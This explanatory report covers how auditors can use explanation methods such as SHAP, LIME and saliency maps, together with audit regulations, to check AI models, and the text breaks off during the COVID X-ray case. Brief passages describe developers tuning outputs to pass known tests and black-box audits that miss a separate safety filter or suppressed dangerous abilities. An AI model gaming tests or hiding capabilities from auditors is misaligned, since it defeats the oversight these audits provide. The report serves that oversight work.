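# How auditors can use explanation methods to check AI model development, and what explanations can prove

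## What an auditor must establish, and when an explanation counts as evidence

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic check, by someone other than its builders, of whether stated claims or requirements about the system hold. The core of the system is a model, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers (its parameters) that a training procedure has fitted to data. Some models are short enough to read, but others have millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell by looking at them why the model gave a particular output. Explanation methods partly address this problem by producing an account of why a model gave an output, or of how it behaves in general. An auditor might hope to use such accounts as evidence that developers built the model properly, that it works properly, or both.

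The running example is an invented lender whose model scores each applicant on income, savings and a rating of their postcode. Applicants who score above a cut-off get a loan. The postcode rating may help predict who repays, but it may also be a proxy, meaning an input that carries information about a protected trait such as ethnicity.

### Who conducts audits

The word "audit" comes from finance, but much of the method comes from research on discrimination. In an audit study, as Kun explains in *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), two testers who are alike in almost everything except, say, ethnicity approach the same landlord, and researchers record many such pairs to see whether the treatment differs. Social scientists began running these studies on employers and lenders in the 1960s, the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa says in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). Metaxa counts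 a dispute over airline bookings among the earliest audits of an automated system. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from search results in SABRE, a booking system American Airlines had built for travel agents, and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias".

Metaxa therefore treats an AI audit as an external examination, done without direct access to the system's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead calls for verification of the most capable general-purpose systems to rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The broad definition above covers both approaches.

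*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by who engages them. An internal auditor works for the organisation under audit. An external auditor is independent but under contract to that organisation. A third-party auditor, such as a regulator, journalist or non-profit researcher, has no such contract. The lender's internal auditor might be its own risk department, its external auditor an accountancy firm, and its third-party auditors the financial regulator and a newspaper. Other writers, including Brundage and colleagues, also use "third party" for firms that the developer pays.

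Auditors with more access tend to be less independent. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, says the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that does it, and would call a product team's check of its own work an evaluation instead. A firm hired to do an audit sees more than a newspaper can, but the client pays it. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as failures of auditors who drew most of their revenue from a few large clients. They add that current evaluators of AI companies depend on those companies' goodwill for access, and sometimes for funding.

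### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-, grey- and white-box access to a model, and adds "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and code.

| Access | What the auditor can do | With the lender's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs | Submit made-up applicants who differ only in postcode rating |
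| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as probabilities | See the estimated chance of default behind each yes or no |
| White-box | Inspect parameters and internal computations, and train the model further | Trace how the postcode rating enters the calculation |
| Documents, data and code | Study how the developers built and deployed the model | Read the memo that justified buying the postcode rating |

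An auditor using black-box testing can't try every possible input, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination even though its reasoning is still biased.

Cen and Alur nonetheless treat black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit, with good reason, because it yields evidence about the actual model. The same training data can lead to many different models, depending on later choices about architecture and settings, so an auditor who has read only the data cannot say how the finished model behaves. An auditor who has read only the training procedure cannot say either. But they concede that the finished model alone gives no insight into the developers'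 process and reasoning, and the two papers agree on this point.

Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators of frontier systems had only black-box access at the end of 2025. Their paper proposes four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and combines black-box testing with a limited set of internal documents. Auditors get white-box access to all models only from the third level up, and Brundage and colleagues did not consider the third level feasible in January 2026. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out material deception by the company.

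AI companies have since promised auditors more access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (GovAI, September 2026) describes a commitment by the heads of frontier AI companies to host independent evaluators and give them employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement gave them less than the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the leading labs agreed in December to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month.

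### Sound development and good results

An auditor of the lender may be testing the claim that the lender developed the model soundly or the claim that the model's results are good. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, makes a similar distinction in *What goes into an explanation?*, part of its guidance on explaining AI decisions. Process-based explanations demonstrate good governance across a system's design and use, while outcome-based explanations clarify the result of a specific decision. The guidance names auditors as one of the audiences and applies the distinction to six kinds of content. For data, one of the six, a process-based explanation covers where the training data came from, who chose it and how the organisation checked its quality, while an outcome-based explanation covers which data about this applicant went into this decision.

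In an audit, outcome evidence is evidence about the model's results, both single decisions and bulk results such as error rates and approval rates by group. Process evidence is evidence about how the developers built the model, and it consists of data records, code, logs, and plans that they fixed in advance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "reviewability" to mean having such documentation and logs available for inspection.

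Either claim can hold without the other. The lender might document every choice, test the postcode rating for links with ethnicity, and still build a model that misjudges applicants once a recession changes who repays. A careless competitor might keep no records and, by luck, build a model that judges applicants well.

Two real cases show the difference between evidence about a system's outcomes and evidence about its design. Metaxa's group collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions about abortion law in the United States and scored them against the actual law. Accuracy averaged about 78% across the states, ranging from 44% for North Dakota to 99% for Vermont. This is strong evidence about outcomes, and the group didn't need to know how the chatbots were trained. The second case concerns a design choice. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's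 news feed gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have pushed the company to justify the weighting or drop it.

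Auditors sometimes need process evidence even to judge outcomes. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* asks for confirmation that a system's actual outcome meets criteria that the team set during design. If the lender decided how large a gap in approval rates to tolerate only after seeing the gap, it would fail this test, however small the gap was. An auditor would need dated records to find out when the lender made that decision.

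### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the lender's model turning down a particular applicant. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across its inputs, such as how much the postcode rating matters over the whole pool of applicants.

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its calculation, so the calculation itself can serve as the explanation. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (Leben, 2023) gives the example of the classic American FICO credit score, a weighted sum with 35% of the weight on payment history, 30% on amounts owed, 15% on length of credit history, and 10% each on new credit and credit mix. For a model that people cannot read directly, such as a large neural network, people can instead compute a post hoc explanation after training. This explanation comes from a separate calculation, so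 it can be wrong about the model. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what drives the model's behaviour.

Explanations also differ in form. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in an output. For example, low income might account for 30% of the push towards rejecting a loan application. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as that the applicant would have got the loan with savings of £5,000 instead of £3,000. Leben separates both from recourse, which is advice on how the applicant could do better next time.

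### Evidence as a matter of likelihoods

Suppose the auditor obtains a global explanation of the lender's model and it looks clean, because income and savings dominate and the postcode rating hardly matters. A clean explanation is evidence of a sound model only if sound models are more likely than unsound ones to produce one. If both produce clean explanations equally often, the auditor has learned nothing about whether this model is sound, however detailed or plausible the explanation is.

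Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this into arithmetic. Say that 80% of models like the lender's are sound. Say also that a clean-looking explanation appears for 95% of the sound ones and for 70% of the unsound ones. Then

P(sound | clean) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.76 / 0.90 ≈ 0.84.

The same sum is easier to see as a count of 1,000 models.

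| Explanation | Sound models | Unsound models | Share that is sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 760 | 140 | 84% |
| Suspicious | 40 | 60 | 40% |

A clean explanation raises the auditor's confidence that the model is sound only from 80% to about 84%, while a suspicious one lowers it to 40%. The effects differ because a clean result is only 1.36 times as likely from a sound model as from an unsound one (0.95 / 0.70), while a suspicious result is six times as likely from an unsound model as from a sound one (0.30 / 0.05). Even so, four in ten models with suspicious explanations are sound, so a suspicious explanation is a reason to investigate further but is far from enough to conclude that the model is unsound.

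These figures are invented, but the experiments in later sections give evidence about the real rates. The most important figure is the 70% of unsound models that produce a clean explanation. It would have to fall to 20% for a clean explanation to raise confidence from 80% to 95%.

Whatever the figures, the auditor's average confidence after seeing the result, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal their confidence beforehand. Here, with a 90% chance of a clean result and a 10% chance of a suspicious one, the average is exactly 80%, where it started. A clean result can therefore raise the auditor's confidence only if a suspicious result was possible and would have lowered it. If a method would give a clean explanation for every model, its clean explanations are not evidence.

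Cen and Alur reach a similar conclusion using statistical hypothesis testing. They judge an audit by its false positive rate, the chance that it flags a compliant system, and its true positive rate, the chance that it flags a non-compliant one. In the invented figures, these are 5% and 30%. A 5% false positive rate is acceptable by the usual conventions, but the test misses seven in ten unsound models.

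They also show that the auditor's starting presumption determines who carries the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes compliance, the lender has little reason to volunteer information, since only strong evidence of non-compliance can change the finding. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the lender must provide evidence of compliance, and a clean explanation is an obvious choice. An auditor who accepted that explanation as sufficient would pass 70% of the unsound models.

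This doesn't settle what "sound" means, and an auditor has to work out the likelihoods separately for each claim. Suppose the lender bought the postcode rating on a hunch and never tested it, and training happened to give it almost no weight. A clean explanation, showing that the model barely uses the rating, would be perfectly faithful. It might provide some evidence about approval rates, but it would provide almost none about whether the lender had taken care, because careful and careless lenders can both end up with a small weight on postcode.

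### Leben's argument: explanations as evidence about fairness

Leben starts from the person who receives the decision. The article opens with a Californian who had a FICO score of 820 but could not get a Bank of America credit card, partly because of a score from another company's neural network. He could get no satisfactory information about it. Leben argues that explanations are valuable to people in this position to the extent that they provide evidence on whether the past decision was fair.

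On this view, two kinds of counterfactual can be evidence that a decision was fair. Positive evidence shows that a change within the applicant's control would have led to approval, and negative evidence shows that changing an irrelevant or protected attribute would have made no difference. Both rest on the liberal egalitarian principle that only features plausibly under people's control can justify treating them differently. Positive evidence comes in degrees. "You would have been approved if you had paid off $2,000 of debt" is better evidence of a fair decision than a counterfactual that requires paying off $5,000, and much better than one that also requires a change of career.

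Leben therefore ranks the other forms of explanation lower. An applicant who learns that income was the largest factor in a rejection still does not know how much more income would have been enough. Offering recourse is kind, but a company that decided fairly does not owe anyone personal advice. Leben admits that the psychological half of the thesis, that fairness is what people want from explanations, is speculative, but the moral half does not depend on it.

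One objection is that nobody can change a trait like race while holding the rest of a person's life constant. Leben replies that the test really varies the features that best predict race, and that the result is still evidence about whether race played a part. This reply is needed in the case of the lender, whose model has no input for ethnicity. Changing the ethnicity on an application form cannot alter the score, whether or not the model is fair, so the result is not evidence of fairness. Changing the postcode rating is a real test, because an unfair model could fail it.

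Auditors need to take similar care with positive evidence. The explanation "With a higher income you would have got the loan" is true of nearly every lending model, fair or unfair. An auditor would learn more from how much higher the income had to be, and from whether an applicant with the same income and savings but a better-rated postcode would have needed the same rise.

A harder problem is that Leben's account of fairness concerns individuals, while many audits compare groups. Leben cites 2019 figures that put median wealth in the United States at about $24,000 for Black families and $188,000 for White families. A model that looked only at relevant financial features could satisfy every individual counterfactual and still approve White applicants at much higher rates. Leben acknowledges the conflict and suggests ways to handle it, such as comparing groups only among equally qualified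 applicants, but does not choose between them. The lender's auditor could therefore find no fault in any explanation and still need to account for the difference in approval rates.

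## What audit rules require developers to disclose

Auditors can weigh only the evidence they are given, which often depends on what the law requires developers to disclose. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation from 2024, has one of the most detailed lists of required disclosures. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include systems that score people's creditworthiness, so the lender would have to comply if it did business in the EU. The Act distinguishes between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. The lender is both because it built the model it uses.

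### Technical documentation in the EU

Article 11 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which include the system's general logic, the goal it optimises, "the relevance of the different parameters", and the key design choices with the reasons for them. The provider must also describe where the training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned the data. The documentation must include the test metrics, any potentially discriminatory impacts, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons".

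The lender would have to write down where it got the postcode rating and why it chose to use it. Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand, and signed and dated reports help an auditor check that they did.

Most of this is process evidence, though the file must also include outcome evidence, such as the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which it will be used. Annex IV does not require any particular kind of explanation, such as a feature attribution or a counterfactual. The lender could cover "the relevance of the different parameters" with a written paragraph or a chart of attributions. If it chose the chart, the annex would not require it to show that the attributions were faithful to the model.

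Article 13 requires providers to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The phrase "where applicable" appears to allow for a system that has no such ability. If the lender had bought its model from a vendor, these instructions might be the only information its risk department had. Because the lender built the model itself, Article 13 does not require it to disclose anything to anyone outside the company.

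### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own documentation, quality management and development process, and declares that the system conforms. This is not an audit, because no outsider takes part. Credit scoring follows this procedure, as do nearly all the other high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is an outside organisation designated by a member state, assesses conformity. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can require one, mainly where the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards. The notified body reads the documentation and, where relevant to its task, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand more evidence, and must run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can see the trained model's parameters (white-box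 access) only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means of checking conformity have proved insufficient.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives stronger powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises certain AI systems directly. The office can order companies to provide access to those systems and explain them, and it can copy records, question staff and appoint independent auditors. An explanation here can be an employee's spoken answer. The office can impose daily penalties to compel correct and complete answers during an inspection, but the Act has no comparable procedure for an attribution chart in a technical file. The lender would normally answer to its national financial supervisor rather than to the AI Office.

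The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. According to the recitals, the reason was delays in writing technical standards and setting up national assessment bodies. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses.

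The rules do not apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the lender launched its model in November 2027 and then did not change the model's design, the lender would not have to produce the file.

### What a rejected applicant can demand

Article 86 gives anyone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't include access to the technical file, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a similar one.

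It is also unclear how useful the right is at present. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the 2026 amendments did not change the Act's general application date, except for provisions with their own dates. The amendments postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86.

For now, a rejected applicant has more to gain from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that phrase means.

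The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that implied very good credit standing. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false, since the actual assessment had led to a refusal.

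That court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score. With that list, CK could have tested the company's account, because a false description of the rule would probably not reproduce other people's scores.

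The Court of Justice held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A detailed description of every step isn't enough, and neither is a complex formula, which most people could not understand. For profiling of this kind, the judges suggested it might be enough to tell the applicant how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, the kind Leben ranks highest.

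The judgment requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain the mismatch between the score it sent CK and the real assessment, but not to disclose the expert's list of comparison scores, so CK might not be able to check the explanation. If a company says that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The regulator or court could use the material to check the company's account, but the ruling requires it only to balance the competing rights.

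### Outcome ratios and conceptual soundness

Under New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, employers who use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnicities. To do this, the auditor needs records of the tool's results and of candidates' groups, but not the model, the training data or any account of how the tool works.

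The law doesn't set a ratio at which a tool fails, so an employer can publish a poor result and still meet the audit requirement, although other laws against discrimination also apply. If an auditor examined the lender in the same way, the ratios could show that one ethnic group got far fewer loans, but not whether the postcode rating was responsible.

US banking regulators are more interested in why a model should work. For 15 years their main reference was guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 as SR 11-7. The three federal banking agencies replaced it in April 2026, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance keeps two components of model validation that correspond closely to process and outcome evidence. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*,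 a review of "conceptual soundness" covers the assumptions, judgements and choice of data behind a model, as well as how the developers built and tested it. "Outcomes analysis" compares the model's outputs with what happened.

KPMG's summary lists interpretability measures under conceptual soundness. To check conceptual soundness, a validator at the lender would ask why a postcode rating should predict repayment at all. That question would become urgent if an explanation showed that the rating dominated the score. The validator would not need an explanation to compare predicted and actual defaults later.

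But the OCC says that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative and agentic AI because they consider it too new and fast-moving. If a bank replaced its scoring model with a large language model, the guidance might therefore no longer cover the system. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

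### State laws on frontier models

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. The audit requirement starts in January 2028 and covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with biological weapons. It must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with this and related duties.

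The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and even note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls and describe any material departure from the rules. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

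The audit mainly covers process. The Act specifies the topics a framework must cover but leaves each company to set its own risk thresholds, so a company with a lax framework could pass by following it. The auditor must explain any departure from the rules, but not the model's behaviour.

An auditor may still be able to get access to the model itself, because the audited duties include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who doubted a company's claim that its model could not help to build a weapon could argue that testing the model was reasonably necessary. But the Act does not expressly guarantee access to parameters, and a company might well resist.

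Critics doubted whether anyone could do these audits well. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that a Republican leader in the state senate saw nothing in an early version of the bill to stop a next-door neighbour from serving as auditor. Amendments then tightened the requirements, but the industry group TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of candidates, because accountancy firms may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires.

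California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an audit. California has instead begun to regulate the auditors. In September 2026 its governor signed SB 813. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register and bans unregistered firms from selling AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. These measures may eventually give auditors a common standard, which would partly address TechNet's objection, but they don't require any developer to give auditors access to its files.

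### The White House accord

At the federal level, there is only a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (by then part of SpaceX), along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Trump. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord also states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

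Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. The internal controls are supposed to monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, which is roughly whether it pursues the aims its developers intended. That could be hard to audit, and an auditor might want white-box access. The evaluation requirements Duball describes are broad and do not specify what access the auditor will get.

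The timetable that Stan reports gives the six companies until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are any agreed standards to audit against. There is no deadline for them to finish.

### How much access is enough

| Rule | What an outside auditor or authority receives | Explanation of the model |
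| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, self-assessment | Nothing before launch, but authorities can request the file | General logic and design choices |
| EU AI Act, notified body | The file and data, with parameters as a last resort | General logic and design choices |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Disputed secrets, for a regulator or court | Required for the individual decision |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Results by group | Not required |
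| US bank guidance | No fixed list | Interpretability measures, not enforceable |
| Illinois Act | Materials "reasonably necessary" to judge compliance | Not required |
| White House accord | No announced level of access | No announced requirement |

Casper and colleagues would find most of these entitlements too weak. Besides the problems of untested inputs and developers who prepare for known tests, they argue that black-box access prevents auditors from examining a system's parts separately. A chatbot might refuse dangerous requests only because a separate filter blocks them, and an auditor who sees only the final answers might wrongly conclude that the model itself is safe. They also argue that explanation methods that use only inputs and outputs are often unreliable. Black-box tests that find a failure also give little indication of its cause.

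White-box access allows more powerful tests. An auditor can search for failures by calculating which small changes to an input would move the model fastest towards a bad output, rather than by guessing. The auditor can also briefly train a copy of the model further to see whether dangerous abilities suppressed by safety training return.

Casper and colleagues' argument is much stronger when an auditor can't test every case. The lender's model has three inputs. With 100 levels of income, 100 of savings and 10 postcode ratings, an auditor could test every combination with 100,000 queries and would then know almost everything about how the model behaves. But for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of just 20 words.

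Cen and Alur compare types of access by what the auditor wants to find out. Training data can show that the lender had very few past borrowers from certain areas. The training procedure can show what the developers set the model to optimize, as with Facebook's weighting of reactions. Their minimum for an audit is black-box access to the finished model, which neither of these can replace. Local Law 144 does not guarantee that access, because an auditor who receives a table of past results cannot choose new inputs. An Illinois auditor who saw only documents would also lack it, despite knowing far more about the company.

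Developers have serious reasons to resist further disclosure. Someone who steals a frontier model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards, and training data may contain personal information or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can use a model's internals without taking them away. A developer could provide an interface that runs white-box tests and returns the results, or let auditors work on secure premises under strict confidentiality. Illinois has adopted something like the second arrangement for documents. However, an auditor who cannot copy material or take notes will struggle to support a disputed finding, and another auditor will struggle to repeat the work.

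A developer that wants to keep its model secret may offer an explanation instead of access. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about "equal weighting" shows why accepting such an explanation is risky. CK could see that the statement didn't fit the decision only because she already knew the operator had turned her down, and she had no other applicants' scores to test it against.

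## Feature attribution as a test for wrong reasons

Dun & Bradstreet's statement to CK that it had given certain data "equal weighting" was a rough feature attribution. An auditor with access to the model can compute a more exact one, usually to catch a model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Accuracy tests can miss such a model if the wrong reasons also lead to right answers on the test data.

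### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP is one of the most widely used attribution methods. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed it to unify six earlier methods. It uses Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between one output and a baseline, usually the model's average output.

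The auditor starts from the baseline, as if knowing nothing about the applicant, and then reveals the inputs one at a time. At each step the auditor averages the model's output over possible values of the inputs that are still hidden, and credits the newly revealed input with the change. The change can depend on the order, so the auditor repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. As a formula, the attribution for input i is

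φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when the auditor knows only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains only one of the other inputs, and 1/3 when S contains both.

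The baseline plus all the attributions must equal the model's actual output, a condition Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy this condition and two others. A missing input must get zero, and an input's attribution must never fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

Suppose the lender's score is 2 × income + savings + postcode rating, with each input on a small points scale, and an applicant needs 10 for approval. The average applicant scores 12. An applicant with an income of 3, savings of 2 and a postcode rating of 0 scores 8, so the lender rejects them.

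| Input | Average | This applicant | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 4 | 3 | 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 |
| Savings | 2 | 2 | 1 × (2 − 2) = 0 |
| Postcode rating | 2 | 0 | 1 × (0 − 2) = −2 |

The attributions add up to −4, which is the gap between 12 and 8. The shortcut in the table, weight times distance from the average, works because this model only adds its inputs together. (Lundberg and Lee's paper prints the starting value for such models as the constant term, which is 0 here, but the sum works only if it is the average score of 12.)

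The order in which the auditor reveals the values would matter if the lender took a further 4 points from anyone below average on both income and postcode. An auditor starting from the average applicant would see this penalty only after revealing both values, so whichever came later would be assigned all 4 points. Averaging over the orders assigns 2 points to each.

### What the auditor may infer

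If the attributions are faithful, income and postcode contributed equally to this applicant's below-average score. The zero for savings means that the applicant's savings are average, not that the model ignores savings. With 2 more points of savings, the applicant would have got the loan.

The auditor also needs to choose the baseline carefully. The applicant was only 2 points short of approval, but the attributions account for a gap of 4 because they are measured from the average applicant, not the cut-off. The auditor could instead compare the applicant with somebody who only just got a loan.

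| Comparison (income, savings, postcode) | Score | Income | Savings | Postcode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average applicant (4, 2, 2) | 12 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Borderline applicant who earns more (4, 2, 0) | 10 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline applicant from a better-rated area (3, 2, 2) | 10 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Every row is calculated correctly for the same model and the same rejection. A lender that wanted to play down the postcode rating could report only the comparison with the higher earner, so the auditor should choose the baseline before seeing any results.

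None of these figures shows that using the postcode is wrong. The auditor would next change the rating in the model to check that the score moves as the attribution implies, and repeat the analysis for many applicants. The lender should then have to show that the rating predicts repayment among people with the same income and savings, and produce records of why it bought the rating. The auditor would also need approval rates by ethnic group, which attributions do not provide.

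### LIME, saliency maps and partial dependence plots

LIME approximates the model around a single case with a simpler one. It makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs them through the model, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original data counting most in the fit. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings do not guarantee that the attributions add up to the model's output.

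In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues tried LIME on a credit model they had trained on public loan data to 74% accuracy. The model gave one applicant an 82% chance of being a bad risk, and LIME identified a low checking account balance and a low age as the main reasons. An internal auditor would want to ask about the model's use of age.

A saliency map scores every pixel of an image and displays the scores as a heatmap. Simple versions calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts with the output and passes it back through the model, dividing it among the parts that produced it, until it reaches the pixels, whose scores add up to the output. Both calculations require white-box access.

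A partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes with one input. The auditor sets every applicant's postcode rating to 0 and averages the scores, then does the same for 1, 2 and so on. For the lender's model, the plot is a straight line that rises by one point for each point of rating. An individual conditional expectation plot is similar but has a separate line for each applicant. Both plots need only black-box access, as do LIME and the general form of SHAP.

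### The horse photographs

Around 1900, a horse called Clever Hans became famous because he seemed able to count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was reading the faces of the people questioning him and could not answer when he couldn't see them. Researchers now use his name for models that rely on an irrelevant cue, or shortcut.

The best-known case in machine learning also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model.

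The network's LRP heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the bottom left corner, where a small tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers cut it out of a picture, the older model no longer classified the picture as a horse, but the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's classification changed from car to horse.

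These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) have since found in *Feature salience* that several attribution methods, including LRP, highlight a watermark whether or not the model has learned to use it. A highlighted tag gives an auditor something to test with edits like the one involving the Ferrari.

The network also used a shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues found by grouping heatmaps automatically, because nobody could study thousands of them by eye. The older model's horse heatmaps showed four strategies, two of which relied on the tag. Among the network's aeroplane heatmaps, one group highlighted the padding that developers add to the edges of images to make them square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers.

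According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the photographs came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, and neither the benchmark's organisers nor its users noticed the tags for many years. Ordinary testing could not expose the problem because the test photographs had the same tags.

### The COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) audited this approach. DeGrave explains in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* (Physics World) that the groups had usually shared instructions rather than trained models, so the auditors built hundreds of models from those instructions. The audit therefore tested a development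 method rather than a particular product.

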